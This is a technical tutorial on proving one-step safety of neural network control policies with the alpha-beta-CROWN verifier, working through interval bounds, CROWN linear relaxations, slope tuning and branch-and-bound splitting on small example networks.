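# Certifying one-step safety of a neural policy with alpha-beta-CROWN

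## What one-step safety of a policy means

Alpha-beta-CROWN (often written α,β-CROWN) is a publicly available program that computes guaranteed bounds on a neural network's output over a whole region of inputs. Its methods were developed on classifiers, but they also apply to a policy, which here is a neural network that maps an observed state to an action or to a score for each action. The program can prove that no state in the region leads the policy to an unsafe action. If the user also supplies a model of how the world responds to actions, it can prove that no state in the region leads to an unsafe next state. In both cases, the guarantee covers only one step.

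Policies of this kind are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights by trial and error until its actions earn a high reward. A policy can earn a high average reward and still take a terrible action in some rare state. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a small navigation robot. Its network takes in lidar readings (laser measurements of distance) and information about the goal, and outputs three scores: y₀ for driving forward, y₁ for turning left, and y₂ for turning right. The robot carries out the action with the highest score. When an obstacle is directly ahead, forward must never have the highest score, even if the sensor readings are slightly off.

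To verify a policy, we have to define "slightly off" with numbers. Suppose the obstacle is 1.00 m ahead and the sensor errs by at most 5 cm. The reading can then be anything from 0.95 to 1.05 m. Every other input has its own range, and together the ranges form a box called the input region. (Verification papers often speak of an ℓ∞ ball, the set of points whose every coordinate lies within some ε of a central point.) A user could also choose a larger region, for example by letting the obstacle's distance run from 0.2 to 1.5 m. A proof for that region would be more useful because it covers more situations, but it would also be harder to get.

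The network is usually a ReLU network. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and adds a constant to each; every hidden layer then applies the function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0) to the results. A neuron is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. Once the on/off state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into flat-sided cells, each with its own such function, and the difficulty lies in the number of cells. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) recall in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons in each hidden layer, this number grows at most in proportion to n^((ℓ−1)d). For a modest policy with eight inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the formula gives about 8 × 10²⁸. This is an upper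 bound, and a given network may have far fewer cells, but it would be unwise to plan on listing them one by one.

### The question put formally

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, state the general problem: given a network f, a region X of inputs and a property of the output, does f(x) have the property for every x in X? In practice the property mostly comes down to the sign of one number. Take a quantity computed from the output that matters for safety, choose the threshold τ that it must reach, and subtract. The result is the safety margin m(x), and a negative margin is a violation. The question becomes whether

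m(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X,

or, put differently, whether the smallest value of m over the whole box is at least zero.

For the robot, m(x) = max(y₁, y₂) − y₀ and τ = 0, provided that ties go to turning. Since max(y₁, y₂) = y₂ + ReLU(y₁ − y₂), the margin is the output of another ReLU network, slightly larger than the policy, and the verifier can treat the safety condition as extra layers.

The conventions for writing a safety property are easy to confuse. Marzari and colleagues define their output set as the set of unsafe outputs, but then write the robot's property as max(y₁, y₂) > y₀, which is the safe condition. In the standard file format of the yearly verification competition, VNN-COMP, a specification describes the counterexample, meaning an input in the region at which the policy breaks the safety condition. Under the competition's rules (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th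 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), a property holds when the specification is unsatisfiable. Someone who writes the safe condition into such a file gets the opposite answer from the one they wanted.

Why not just sample a few million inputs from the box and run the policy on each? One failing sample does settle the matter, in the negative. Passing samples never settle it in the positive, and with ReLU networks the gap between "no failure found" and "no failure exists" can be as wide as one likes. Three neurons are enough to show this. The function

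h(x) = ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − δ) + ReLU(x − a − 2δ)

is zero everywhere except on an interval of width 2δ, where it rises to a small peak and falls back. Multiply it by a large weight, add it to the forward score, and the robot drives into the obstacle for readings in that interval and for no others. If the interval covers one part in 10⁸ of the range, a million random samples have about a 1% chance of landing in it. Training is unlikely to produce exactly this spike, but no passing test rules out something like it.

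A million clean samples do support the claim that violations are rare under the distribution that generated the samples. This can be useful, and Marzari and colleagues review probabilistic methods that make the claim precise. The claim is weaker than it sounds for a policy, because the policy's actions help determine which states come up next. The robot may keep steering itself into a state that is rare in the test set.

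### An unsafe action or an unsafe next state

Two different guarantees go by the name of one-step safety. Action safety puts a condition on the network's output and on nothing else: in this region, forward does not win. The proof needs the network's weights and the box, and no description of floors, walls or wheels. Next-state safety puts the condition on where the system is one step later. It needs a function D that computes the next state from the current state and the action,

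x⁺ = D(x, f(x)),

and a safety condition on x⁺, for instance that the distance left to the obstacle is at least 10 cm.

The verifier handles both in the same way. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes the program as an engine for computation graphs, meaning functions built from elementary operations such as additions, products and ReLUs. The policy, dynamics and safety condition form a single graph F, and the goal is to show that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box. (The paper's inequality is strict, which matters only when F(x) = 0.) Sensor noise affects the policy's input, but the physics acts on the true state, so the correct formula is D(x, f(x + e)), where the error e is an additional input with its own bounds. Action safety doesn't need this extra input because it depends only on the box of possible readings.

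The two certificates rely on different assumptions. Action safety relies on a hand-written rule, such as that turning is fine when there is an obstacle ahead. If the robot is in a corner, turning left scrapes the wall even though the certificate still holds. A next-state certificate would catch this if D includes the wall. But if D underestimates how far the robot rolls before it stops, the proof is true of the modelled robot and possibly false of the real one. When the acceptable actions can be read off the state, as in the obstacle example, the action condition takes less work to check and is easier to audit. Whether a steering angle or motor torque is acceptable depends on speed and position together, so it is often hard to say which actions are safe without a model, and the next-state condition is then the natural choice.

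Action safety is closely related to robustness, a property studied in image classifiers. A classifier is robust at an input if no small perturbation of that input changes its label. The predecessor of alpha-beta-CROWN certified this property in Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Marzari and colleagues point out that safety and robustness may coincide for a policy, so that existing verifiers apply unchanged. This happens when the region is a small neighbourhood of one nominal state and the action chosen at that state is the only acceptable one. The robot does not quite fit this description, because turning left and turning right are both safe. Its policy can be safe without being robust, for example if it turns left at the nominal reading and right at a slightly different one. A policy that drives forward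 at the nominal reading and at every perturbed reading is robust but unsafe. Robustness therefore implies action safety only if the nominal action is safe, which has to be checked separately.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false property. For Xu and colleagues, this means that one can always trust its "yes". A lower bound on the margin is also called sound if no input in the region has a margin below it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound.

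A verifier is complete if, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic, it always either proves or refutes the property. Verifiers that compute a bound once and then stop are incomplete. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Beta-CROWN*, if the lower bound is negative, the true minimum may have either sign, so no conclusion follows. The usual way to make such a method complete is to split the problem into smaller pieces, bound each piece, and repeat. Xu and colleagues noticed that splitting by neuron state is not enough for completeness, although earlier work had mostly assumed that it was. The bounding method must also detect pieces that are empty because their on/off assignments contradict each other. This is presumably why the survey by Marzari and colleagues lists alpha-beta-CROWN as sound and complete with an asterisk. The asterisk indicates that some methods in the table need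 exhaustive splitting or a linear programming solver to be complete.

An incomplete verifier, or a complete one that runs out of time, may leave the user without an answer, but an unsound verifier can give a wrong answer, which defeats the purpose of verification. VNN-COMP 2025 awarded 10 points for a correct answer and none for a timeout or an "unknown", and deducted 150 for a wrong answer, so one wrong answer cancelled fifteen correct ones.

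### Why exact answers are expensive

When the on/off state of every neuron is fixed, checking the property is a linear programming problem, which computers solve quickly. But a network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for a well-known aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons.

There might have been a clever way round the enumeration. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argued that in general there is none, by showing that a verifier could solve 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". It is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The translation is short. Write true as 1 and false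 as 0, and replace "not c" by 1 − c. A clause with the three entries q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which equals 1 if at least one entry is true and 0 if none is. Add up the outputs of all k clauses and declare it unsafe for the sum to reach k. A counterexample is then precisely a satisfying assignment, and a proof of safety is a proof that there is none.

The proof must also force each network input close to 0 or 1, because inputs are real numbers and setting them all to ½ satisfies every clause of any formula. Katz and colleagues added a small subnetwork for this purpose, requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. But this expression is 0 at x = ½, so ½ is still allowed. One way to exclude it is to require ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) = ½, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws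 in both halves of the original proof, the argument that the problem is NP-hard and the argument that it is in NP. They repaired both, so the theorem still holds. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output.

Froese and colleagues later proved that, even for networks with few inputs, enumerating the cells is close to the best possible method in the worst case, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete even for networks four neurons wide with a single input between 0 and 1. A safety proof answers the complementary question, whether every input satisfies the property, which is coNP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) identifies this as the problem that complete verifiers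 such as alpha-beta-CROWN solve.

Perhaps the most important of these results for practitioners is from Bournez and colleagues, who show that even estimating the minimum output to within a certain fixed error is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, any fast method for bounding the margin must therefore be loose on some networks.

All of this concerns worst cases, and trained networks are not designed to be hard to verify. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could often ignore many of the ReLUs, and they proved several properties of the collision-avoidance networks. Still, Zhang and colleagues reported in 2018 that the same solver could need several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation of one input to a 300-neuron network. Their own method took about a minute on one processor core for a network of more than 10,000 neurons, but it gave only a guaranteed lower bound on the size of that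 perturbation, while the solver gave the exact size. A lower bound is enough for a safety proof if it is above the required threshold. Verifiers therefore compute a sound bound quickly first, and run the slower exact computation only where that bound is inconclusive.

### Where the tool comes from

CROWN, the fast method of 2018, encloses each activation function between two straight lines and carries the lines back through the network until they bound the output in terms of the input. Xu, Shi and Zhang (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, extended it from plain layered networks to arbitrary computation graphs and released it as an open-source library, auto_LiRPA. *Fast and Complete* introduced α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent and uses the improved bounds inside a splitting procedure. Wang and colleagues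 developed β-CROWN, which includes the splits in the bound computation; the combined tool, named after both methods, won VNN-COMP in 2021. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) added cutting planes, extra valid constraints that tighten the bound on each piece. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extended the splitting beyond ReLU, which matters for next-state safety because models of physical systems contain products and sines. Most recently, *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) used constraints already produced by the bounding step to cut away parts of the input box that no longer need checking. In the most favourable instances, this removed 96% of the subproblems. With this addition, the tool won again at VNN-COMP 2025.

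## A small policy bounded by intervals and by CROWN

Take the policy

π(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − x₁

on the box where x₁ and x₂ each run from −1 to 1. The inputs could be two scaled sensor readings that sit at zero when nothing is wrong, and the output is the strength of an evasive command. With two neurons there are only four on/off combinations, and each of them turns π into a linear function plus a constant:

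| First neuron (x₁ + x₂) | Second neuron (x₁ − x₂) | π(x) |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0.2 + x₁ |
| on | off | 0.2 + x₂ |
| off | on | 0.2 − x₂ |
| off | off | 0.2 − x₁ |

In every row the variable part equals the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so π(x) = 0.2 + max(|x₁|, |x₂|). The true range is therefore from 0.2 at the origin to 1.2 everywhere on the edge of the box. The command is never negative, which could be a safety requirement. Nobody can write out such a table for a network with hundreds of neurons, so a verifier has to get close to the true range without one.

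### Interval bound propagation

The simplest method pushes a lower and an upper limit forward through the network. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, each lies between 0 and 2. The last term, −x₁, lies between −1 and 1. Adding up the lowest values and then the highest gives

0.2 + 0 + 0 − 1 = −0.8 and 0.2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.2.

Both limits are sound, but the interval is six units wide, while the true range is one unit wide. The lower limit is negative, so the interval also doesn't rule out a negative command.

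These sums combine extremes that no single input produces. The two pre-activations, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, add up to 2x₁. The lower limit requires both ReLUs to be zero and the last term to be −1. If both ReLUs are zero, then z₁ and z₂ are at most zero, so x₁ is also at most zero. But the last term reaches −1 only when x₁ = 1. The upper limit requires three different inputs, with (1, 1) for the first ReLU, (1, −1) for the second, and x₁ = −1 for the last term.

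A bit of algebra shows how much of the loss comes from the shared x₁. Replace x₁ by (z₁ + z₂)/2 and use the identity ReLU(z) − z/2 = |z|/2. The policy becomes

π = 0.2 + |z₁|/2 + |z₂|/2,

and intervals now give 0.2 to 2.2. The policy is the same function as before, yet the lower limit is now exact and the upper limit has dropped by 3. The remaining excess of 1 is there because z₁ and z₂ cannot both be at an extreme: z₁ = 2 forces the input (1, 1), where z₂ = 0.

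The interval calculation follows fixed rules for a general network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes each box by its centre μ and its radius r. A layer that computes Wx + b moves the centre to Wμ + b and changes the radius to |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. In the example, the centre stays at zero and both radii become 1 + 1 = 2. For an activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU or tanh, applying the function to the two ends of an interval gives the ends of the new interval. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) presents the method as a chain of such bounding rules, one for each elementary function, which is why it works on nearly any network. The calculation takes about as much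 computation as running the network twice.

Interval bounds can be too loose to prove much in practice. In their paper on auto_LiRPA, Xu and colleagues tested them on a transformer that classified the sentiment of sentences with 82% accuracy. They tried to prove that each answer was right and would stay right if one word were swapped for a synonym. Intervals proved this for 0.6% of the test sentences, while the tighter linear bounds described below proved it for 65%. On an LSTM, though, the linear bounds proved nothing. When Xu and colleagues trained the transformer with interval bounds in the loss function, intervals proved 76.9%. Gowal and colleagues had already found that networks adapt to the bound used in training until even a crude one becomes fairly tight. If the policy is finished and can't be retrained, the verifier needs a better bound instead.

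Gowal and colleagues merge the last linear layer with the property before they compute any bound, which can tighten the result without extra computation. Suppose the last layer of the robot's network computes y₀ = a for driving forward and y₁ = a + 1 for turning left, with a between 0 and 2. Bounding the scores separately gives y₁ − y₀ ≥ 1 − 2 = −1, while subtracting first gives y₁ − y₀ = 1 for every a. However, merging only recovers the precision lost in that layer, and the example policy's bounds lose precision earlier in the network.

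### Two lines around a ReLU

CROWN tracks how values depend on one another by bounding each neuron's output with functions of its pre-activation z instead of numbers. Suppose l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and ReLU(z) = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and ReLU(z) = 0. Only an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation.

For the upper line, draw the chord from (l, 0) to (u, u). The graph of ReLU bends upward, so it stays below the chord:

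ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This is the best valid straight line, because any other must be at least as high at both ends and therefore everywhere in between.

Unlike the upper line, the lower line leaves us a choice, because it can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. When z is positive, αz ≤ z, and when z is negative, αz ≤ 0, so αz ≤ ReLU(z) for every z.

In Zhang and colleagues' original version of CROWN, α is 1 if u ≥ |l| and 0 otherwise. This choice minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is αl²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. The total area is linear in α, so its minimum is at α = 0 or α = 1. In Fast-Lin, an earlier method, the lower line is always parallel to the upper one. On the larger image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested, their rule raised the certifiable perturbation size by 19 to 26% but took up to about twice the computing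 time.

The rule is still a heuristic, since a small area at each neuron does not guarantee a tight bound at the output. It does not determine a slope for the example policy, because both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2 and every slope leaves the same area. In such a tie, the 2018 rule sets the slope to 1, and the version in the auto_LiRPA paper sets it to 0.

### Carrying the lines back to the input

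With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives

π(x) ≤ 0.2 + [(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1] + [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1] − x₁ = 2.2.

The coefficient of x₁ is ½ + ½ − 1 = 0, and x₂ cancels too. CROWN therefore gives the same upper bound as the algebra with |z₁| and |z₂|, but its substitution works for any network.

For the lower limit, substitute α₁z₁ and α₂z₂:

π(x) ≥ 0.2 + (α₁ + α₂ − 1)x₁ + (α₁ − α₂)x₂.

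The smallest value of the right-hand side over the box is

0.2 − |α₁ + α₂ − 1| − |α₁ − α₂|.

This is −0.8 whichever of 0 and 1 each slope takes, so CROWN with fixed slopes bounds the policy between −0.8 and 2.2. It removes three quarters of the excess in the upper bound and none in the lower bound.

With both slopes at 0, the lower bound is 0.2 − x₁, the piece in the table for both neurons off. The other choices of 0 and 1 give the other three pieces. Since π is the maximum of the four, each piece is a valid lower bound on the whole box, but the lower limit is poor because each piece falls to −0.8 on the side opposite to where it is exact. Slopes between 0 and 1 blend the pieces and can give a better limit, and α-CROWN searches for them automatically.

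The "triangle" relaxation, which Xu and colleagues compare with CROWN's two lines in *Fast and Complete*, is tighter but slower. It keeps the chord above and both of the lines 0 and z below. For the example policy, this would give a lower limit of exactly 0.2. However, the bound is no longer a single linear function, so finding its minimum takes a linear programming solver. When Zhang and colleagues solved such programs for every neuron of some small networks, the computation took orders of magnitude longer than CROWN.

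### The general procedure

In the example policy, both ReLUs have a positive coefficient. In deeper networks many coefficients are negative, and multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The procedure for a lower bound on an output F(x) has to allow for this:

1. Write F as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, plus a constant.
2. Look at the coefficient of each ReLU. If it is positive or zero, replace the ReLU with its lower line; if it is negative, replace the ReLU with its upper line.
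3. The result is a weighted sum of pre-activations. Replace each pre-activation with its own formula in terms of the layer before, and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function a·x + b that is never above F(x) in the region.
5. Minimise this function over the box. Each input with a positive coefficient goes to its lower limit, and each input with a negative one goes to its upper limit.

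An upper bound follows from the same steps with the two lines exchanged and a maximum at the end. In step 5 the minimum has a closed form, a·x₀ + b minus the sum of |aᵢ|rᵢ, where x₀ is the centre of the box and rᵢ is half its width in direction i. Zhang and colleagues give the corresponding formula for other regions, such as a ball that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. In matrix form, as in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025), one round of steps 2 and 3 reads

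A⁽ⁱ⁾ = A⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ D⁽ⁱ⁾ W⁽ⁱ⁾.

Here A holds the current coefficients, W holds the weights, and D is a diagonal matrix with the slopes of the chosen lines. Almost all of the computation is therefore matrix products, which graphics processors do very quickly.

The auto_LiRPA paper has a small network with two hidden layers on which the signs matter. Its inputs are x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 3, and it computes

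- q₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and q₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂,
- p₁ = 4·ReLU(q₁) − 2·ReLU(q₂) and p₂ = 2·ReLU(q₁) + ReLU(q₂),
- F = −2·ReLU(p₁) + ReLU(p₂).

The pre-activation bounds are [−5, 7] for q₁, [−10, 18] for q₂ and [−36, 28] for p₁. Since p₂ is never negative, ReLU(p₂) is just p₂. To bound F from below, start with ReLU(p₁). Its coefficient is −2, so the upper line 0.4375p₁ + 15.75 takes its place, and

F ≥ −0.875p₁ + p₂ − 31.5 = −1.5·ReLU(q₁) + 2.75·ReLU(q₂) − 31.5.

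Now ReLU(q₁) has a negative coefficient, so it needs its upper line, (7q₁ + 35)/12. ReLU(q₂) has a positive coefficient and gets its lower line, which in this example always has slope 0. This leaves

F ≥ −0.875q₁ − 35.875 = −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875.

Both coefficients are negative, so the minimum is at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, where the right-hand side is −42. The network is small enough to work out the true range by going through its linear pieces:

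| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −56 | 32 |
| Linear bounds pushed forward | −56 | 24.3 |
| Linear bounds carried backward | −42 | 24.3 |
| True range | −33 | 18.9 |

The forward variant in the second row expresses every neuron's bounds as linear functions of the input and propagates them layer by layer. It fixes both lines at each neuron before the output determines which one is needed. The backward calculation chooses a line based on the sign of each coefficient, which is already known at that point.

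CROWN can give looser bounds than intervals. For the single neuron ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 2, u is larger than |l|, so the area rule sets α = 1 and CROWN's lower bound is −1. Intervals give 0, which is exact. The auto_LiRPA paper notes that the relaxation is provably tighter than intervals if every lower line has slope 0, but then a neuron that is on over most of its range gets a loose lower line. A verifier can also compute both lower bounds and keep the larger, which is sound because both are.

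### Where the pre-activation bounds come from

Both lines depend on l and u, so CROWN needs limits on every pre-activation before it can bound the output. In the first hidden layer, interval arithmetic gives the exact limits, because each pre-activation is a weighted sum of inputs that vary independently within their ranges. This is why the interval [−2, 2] in the example policy is exact.

From the second layer on, the tightest standard way to bound a neuron's pre-activation is to apply CROWN to it as if it were the output of a shorter network. This requires pre-activation bounds for all earlier layers, so the program works forward from the first layer, finishing each layer before starting the next.

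Most of the computation goes into the pre-activation bounds. Once they are in place, bounding a single output takes about as much work as one gradient computation in training, but every neuron beyond the first layer needs a similar pass to compute its own bounds. Zhang and colleagues put the total for m layers of n neurons at order m²n³. Carrying n sets of coefficients through one n × n weight matrix takes about n³ multiplications, and a neuron in layer k has up to k matrices between it and the input. Doubling the network's width therefore multiplies the work by eight, and doubling its depth by four.

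This computation is manageable for a small policy. With eight inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the program needs 64 backward calculations for the second layer, each giving both l and u, and one more for the margin. For large networks, Xu and colleagues offer combinations in auto_LiRPA that need less computation. One uses intervals for all the hidden layers and runs the backward calculation only for the output. Another propagates linear bounds forward. Its computation grows with the number of inputs instead of the number of neurons, so it would suit a policy with few inputs.

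Bounding the pre-activations with less computation gives looser lines. Suppose a faster method had given [−4, 4] instead of [−2, 2] for the two pre-activations of the example policy. The upper line would become z/2 + 2, and the bound on the command would rise from 2.2 to 4.2. Loose bounds can also make a stable neuron look unstable, so that the program relaxes a neuron it could have treated exactly. This looseness builds up with depth, because loose bounds in one layer lead to looser lines, which lead to looser bounds in the next.

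### Why the bound is sound

The proof follows the procedure backward and checks that each step can only lower the bound. The claim is that at every stage

F(x) ≥ Λ·v(x) + d for every x in the region,

where v(x) stands for the values at the layer the calculation has reached, Λ for their coefficients and d for the constant.

At the start, the two sides are equal. For each term λ·ReLU(z), let L(z) and U(z) be the lower and upper lines, so that L(z) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ U(z). Then λ·ReLU(z) ≥ λ·L(z) if λ ≥ 0, and λ·ReLU(z) ≥ λ·U(z) if λ < 0. The line chosen in step 2 therefore never makes a term larger, so the sum over all neurons is still a lower bound. Step 3 replaces z with its formula, which leaves the value unchanged. When the calculation reaches the input, F(x) ≥ a·x + b holds throughout the region, so the minimum of a·x + b over the region is a lower bound on F.

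The lines enclose the ReLU only between l and u, so the argument above assumes that l and u are sound limits on z. We can prove this by induction over the layers. The limits for the first layer are exact. If the limits for layers 1 to k − 1 are sound, the argument above applies to every neuron in layer k, because its value depends only on those earlier layers. The limits for layer k are then also sound, and the same step repeats up to the output.

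The proof works for any α between 0 and 1, so a badly chosen slope makes the bound loose but never wrong. The program can therefore tune the slopes by any method that keeps them in this range. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover the rounding errors of real computers.

### From layers to computation graphs

The example policy is not strictly a layered network, because the term −x₁ skips the hidden layer and goes straight to the output. Writing −x₁ as 1 − ReLU(x₁ + 1) would make it layered, since the extra neuron is active throughout the box. This is unnecessary with auto_LiRPA, which works on any computation graph, with one node for each elementary operation.

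The backward calculation on a graph starts with coefficient 1 at the output node and 0 everywhere else. The program replaces a node with linear functions of the nodes that feed into it, then adds the resulting coefficients to those nodes' existing coefficients. A node may feed into several others, so the program counts each node's unprocessed successors and processes the node only when none remain. In the example policy, x₁ feeds into three nodes, two of which contribute ½ each to the upper bound and one −1, giving the zero found above. Xu and colleagues prove soundness for any graph without loops. The argument is the same as for layers, with "ReLU" replaced by "any operation that lies between two linear functions".

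This matters for next-state safety, where the state usually appears more than once. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, the policy's action is u = −x, and the next state is x + 0.1u. The true next state is 0.9x, so the system moves toward zero. Interval arithmetic adds [−1, 1] and [−0.1, 0.1] to get [−1.1, 1.1], which can't rule out the state moving outward. The graph calculation adds the coefficients 1 and −0.1 and gets the exact range, [−0.9, 0.9].

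To support a new operation, a developer needs only a rule that encloses it between linear functions. Multiplication is a good example because it has two inputs and appears in most models of physical systems. Let v lie between l_v and u_v, and c between l_c and u_c. The factors v − l_v and c − l_c are never negative, so neither is their product. Multiplying out (v − l_v)(c − l_c) ≥ 0 gives

vc ≥ l_c·v + l_v·c − l_v·l_c.

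The other three combinations of limits work in the same way:

- (u_v − v)(u_c − c) ≥ 0 gives vc ≥ u_c·v + u_v·c − u_v·u_c,
- (u_v − v)(c − l_c) ≥ 0 gives vc ≤ l_c·v + u_v·c − u_v·l_c,
- (v − l_v)(u_c − c) ≥ 0 gives vc ≤ u_c·v + l_v·c − l_v·u_c.

These four inequalities are the McCormick envelopes. Li and colleagues point out that any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, and likewise for the upper bounds, so these weights can be tuned too.

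For example, let c be the evasive command and v the robot's speed, between 1 and 2, and suppose that the robot moves sideways by vc in one step. We want to prove that it always moves at least as far as it would at speed 1, which means vc − c ≥ 0. This is true because vc − c = (v − 1)c and c is positive. With the true range [0.2, 1.2] for c, the first envelope gives vc ≥ 0.2v + c − 0.2. Subtracting c leaves 0.2v − 0.2, which is never negative because v is at least 1, and this proves the condition. Intervals give a lower bound of only 0.2 − 1.2 = −1, which is too weak to prove it.

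If the program uses only CROWN's range for the command, [−0.8, 2.2], the same envelope gives −0.8v + 0.8, which falls to −0.8 at v = 2. The proof fails, even though the relaxation of the product is as tight as possible for that range. A single McCormick bound can be off by up to the product of the two widths, (u_v − l_v)(u_c − l_c), at the corner farthest from where it is exact. Halving both ranges cuts this maximum error to a quarter, which is one reason splitting the input region helps so much when the dynamics contain products.

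CROWN bounds curved functions of one variable with chords and tangents. Where the sine bends downward, for example, the chord between the ends of the input interval lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it; where it bends upward, the chord lies above the curve and any tangent lies below. Li and colleagues list 41 operations that alpha-beta-CROWN supports, including division, square roots, exponentials, trigonometric functions and the convolutions used in image processing.

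## The same policy with alpha, beta and branch and bound

With fixed slopes, CROWN bounds the example policy's output between −0.8 and 2.2, while its true range on the box is 0.2 to 1.2. Alpha-beta-CROWN can make both bounds exact. Better slopes are enough for the lower bound, but the upper bound doesn't depend on the slopes, so the program has to split the problem to tighten it.

### Tuning alpha

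The lower limit as a function of the two slopes was

g(α₁, α₂) = 0.2 − |α₁ + α₂ − 1| − |α₁ − α₂|.

Both absolute values are zero only at α₁ = α₂ = ½, where g is 0.2, the policy's true minimum.

A program can find these slopes by gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves each slope a little in the direction that raises the bound. Both slopes start at 0, where the bound is −0.8. Standard software treats the derivative of |α₁ − α₂| as zero at its kink, so the bound's derivative with respect to each slope is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the bound rises to −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0 and finally 0.2. The program could stop after the fourth step, because a bound of 0 proves that the command is never negative.

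Stopping early is safe because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound. Wang and colleagues ran just 20 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient ascent, for each bound. In the example g is concave, so every local maximum is also the global one. In deeper networks the slopes of different layers multiply one another, and the search can end at slopes that give a valid but looser bound than the best slopes would.

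The number of slopes can be large because each pre-activation bound comes from its own backward calculation, and the best slopes for one neuron's bound may not be the best for another's. For a policy with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, all unstable, the lower and upper bounds on the second layer could use 2 × 64 × 64 = 8,192 slopes, and the output bound another 128. To keep the search manageable, Wang and colleagues let all neurons in a layer share one set of slopes.

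None of this changes the upper limit of 2.2, which depends only on the upper lines, and those have no free slope. (Where a ReLU has a negative coefficient, α matters for upper bounds too.)

### Splitting the box or the neurons

Branch and bound splits an undecided problem into smaller ones, bounds each, and splits again wherever the bound isn't good enough. The largest upper bound among the pieces is an upper bound for the whole box.

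Cut the box at x₁ = 0 and take the right half, where x₁ runs from 0 to 1. Both pre-activations, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, now lie between −1 and 2 instead of −2 and 2. The upper line through (−1, 0) and (2, 2) is 2(z + 1)/3, so

π(x) ≤ 0.2 + 2(z₁ + 1)/3 + 2(z₂ + 1)/3 − x₁ = 1.53 + x₁/3,

which is at most 1.87. The left half gives the same limit. Cutting both halves again at x₂ = 0 leaves four squares, and the limit falls to 1.7.

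The program can instead split by neuron state. If the first neuron is on, π(x) = 0.2 + x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and relaxing the remaining ReLU gives the upper bound 1.2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, which still reaches 2.2 at (1, 1). If the first neuron is off, the bound also reaches 2.2, at (−1, −1). Splitting the second neuron too leaves no ReLU to relax. The four cases are the linear pieces 0.2 + x₁, 0.2 + x₂, 0.2 − x₂ and 0.2 − x₁, each with a maximum of 1.2.

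| Rounds of splitting | Pieces | Upper limit, splitting the box | Upper limit, splitting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.87 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

Splitting the box gradually improves the bound, because smaller ranges bring the lines closer to the ReLU, but the bound never reaches 1.2. Some box always contains the corner (1, 1), where z₂ = 0, and z₂ takes both signs in that box however small it is. If that box is a square of side h ≤ 1, its bound is 1.2 + h/2. Splitting can therefore prove π ≤ 1.3, but it would never finish proving π ≤ 1.2.

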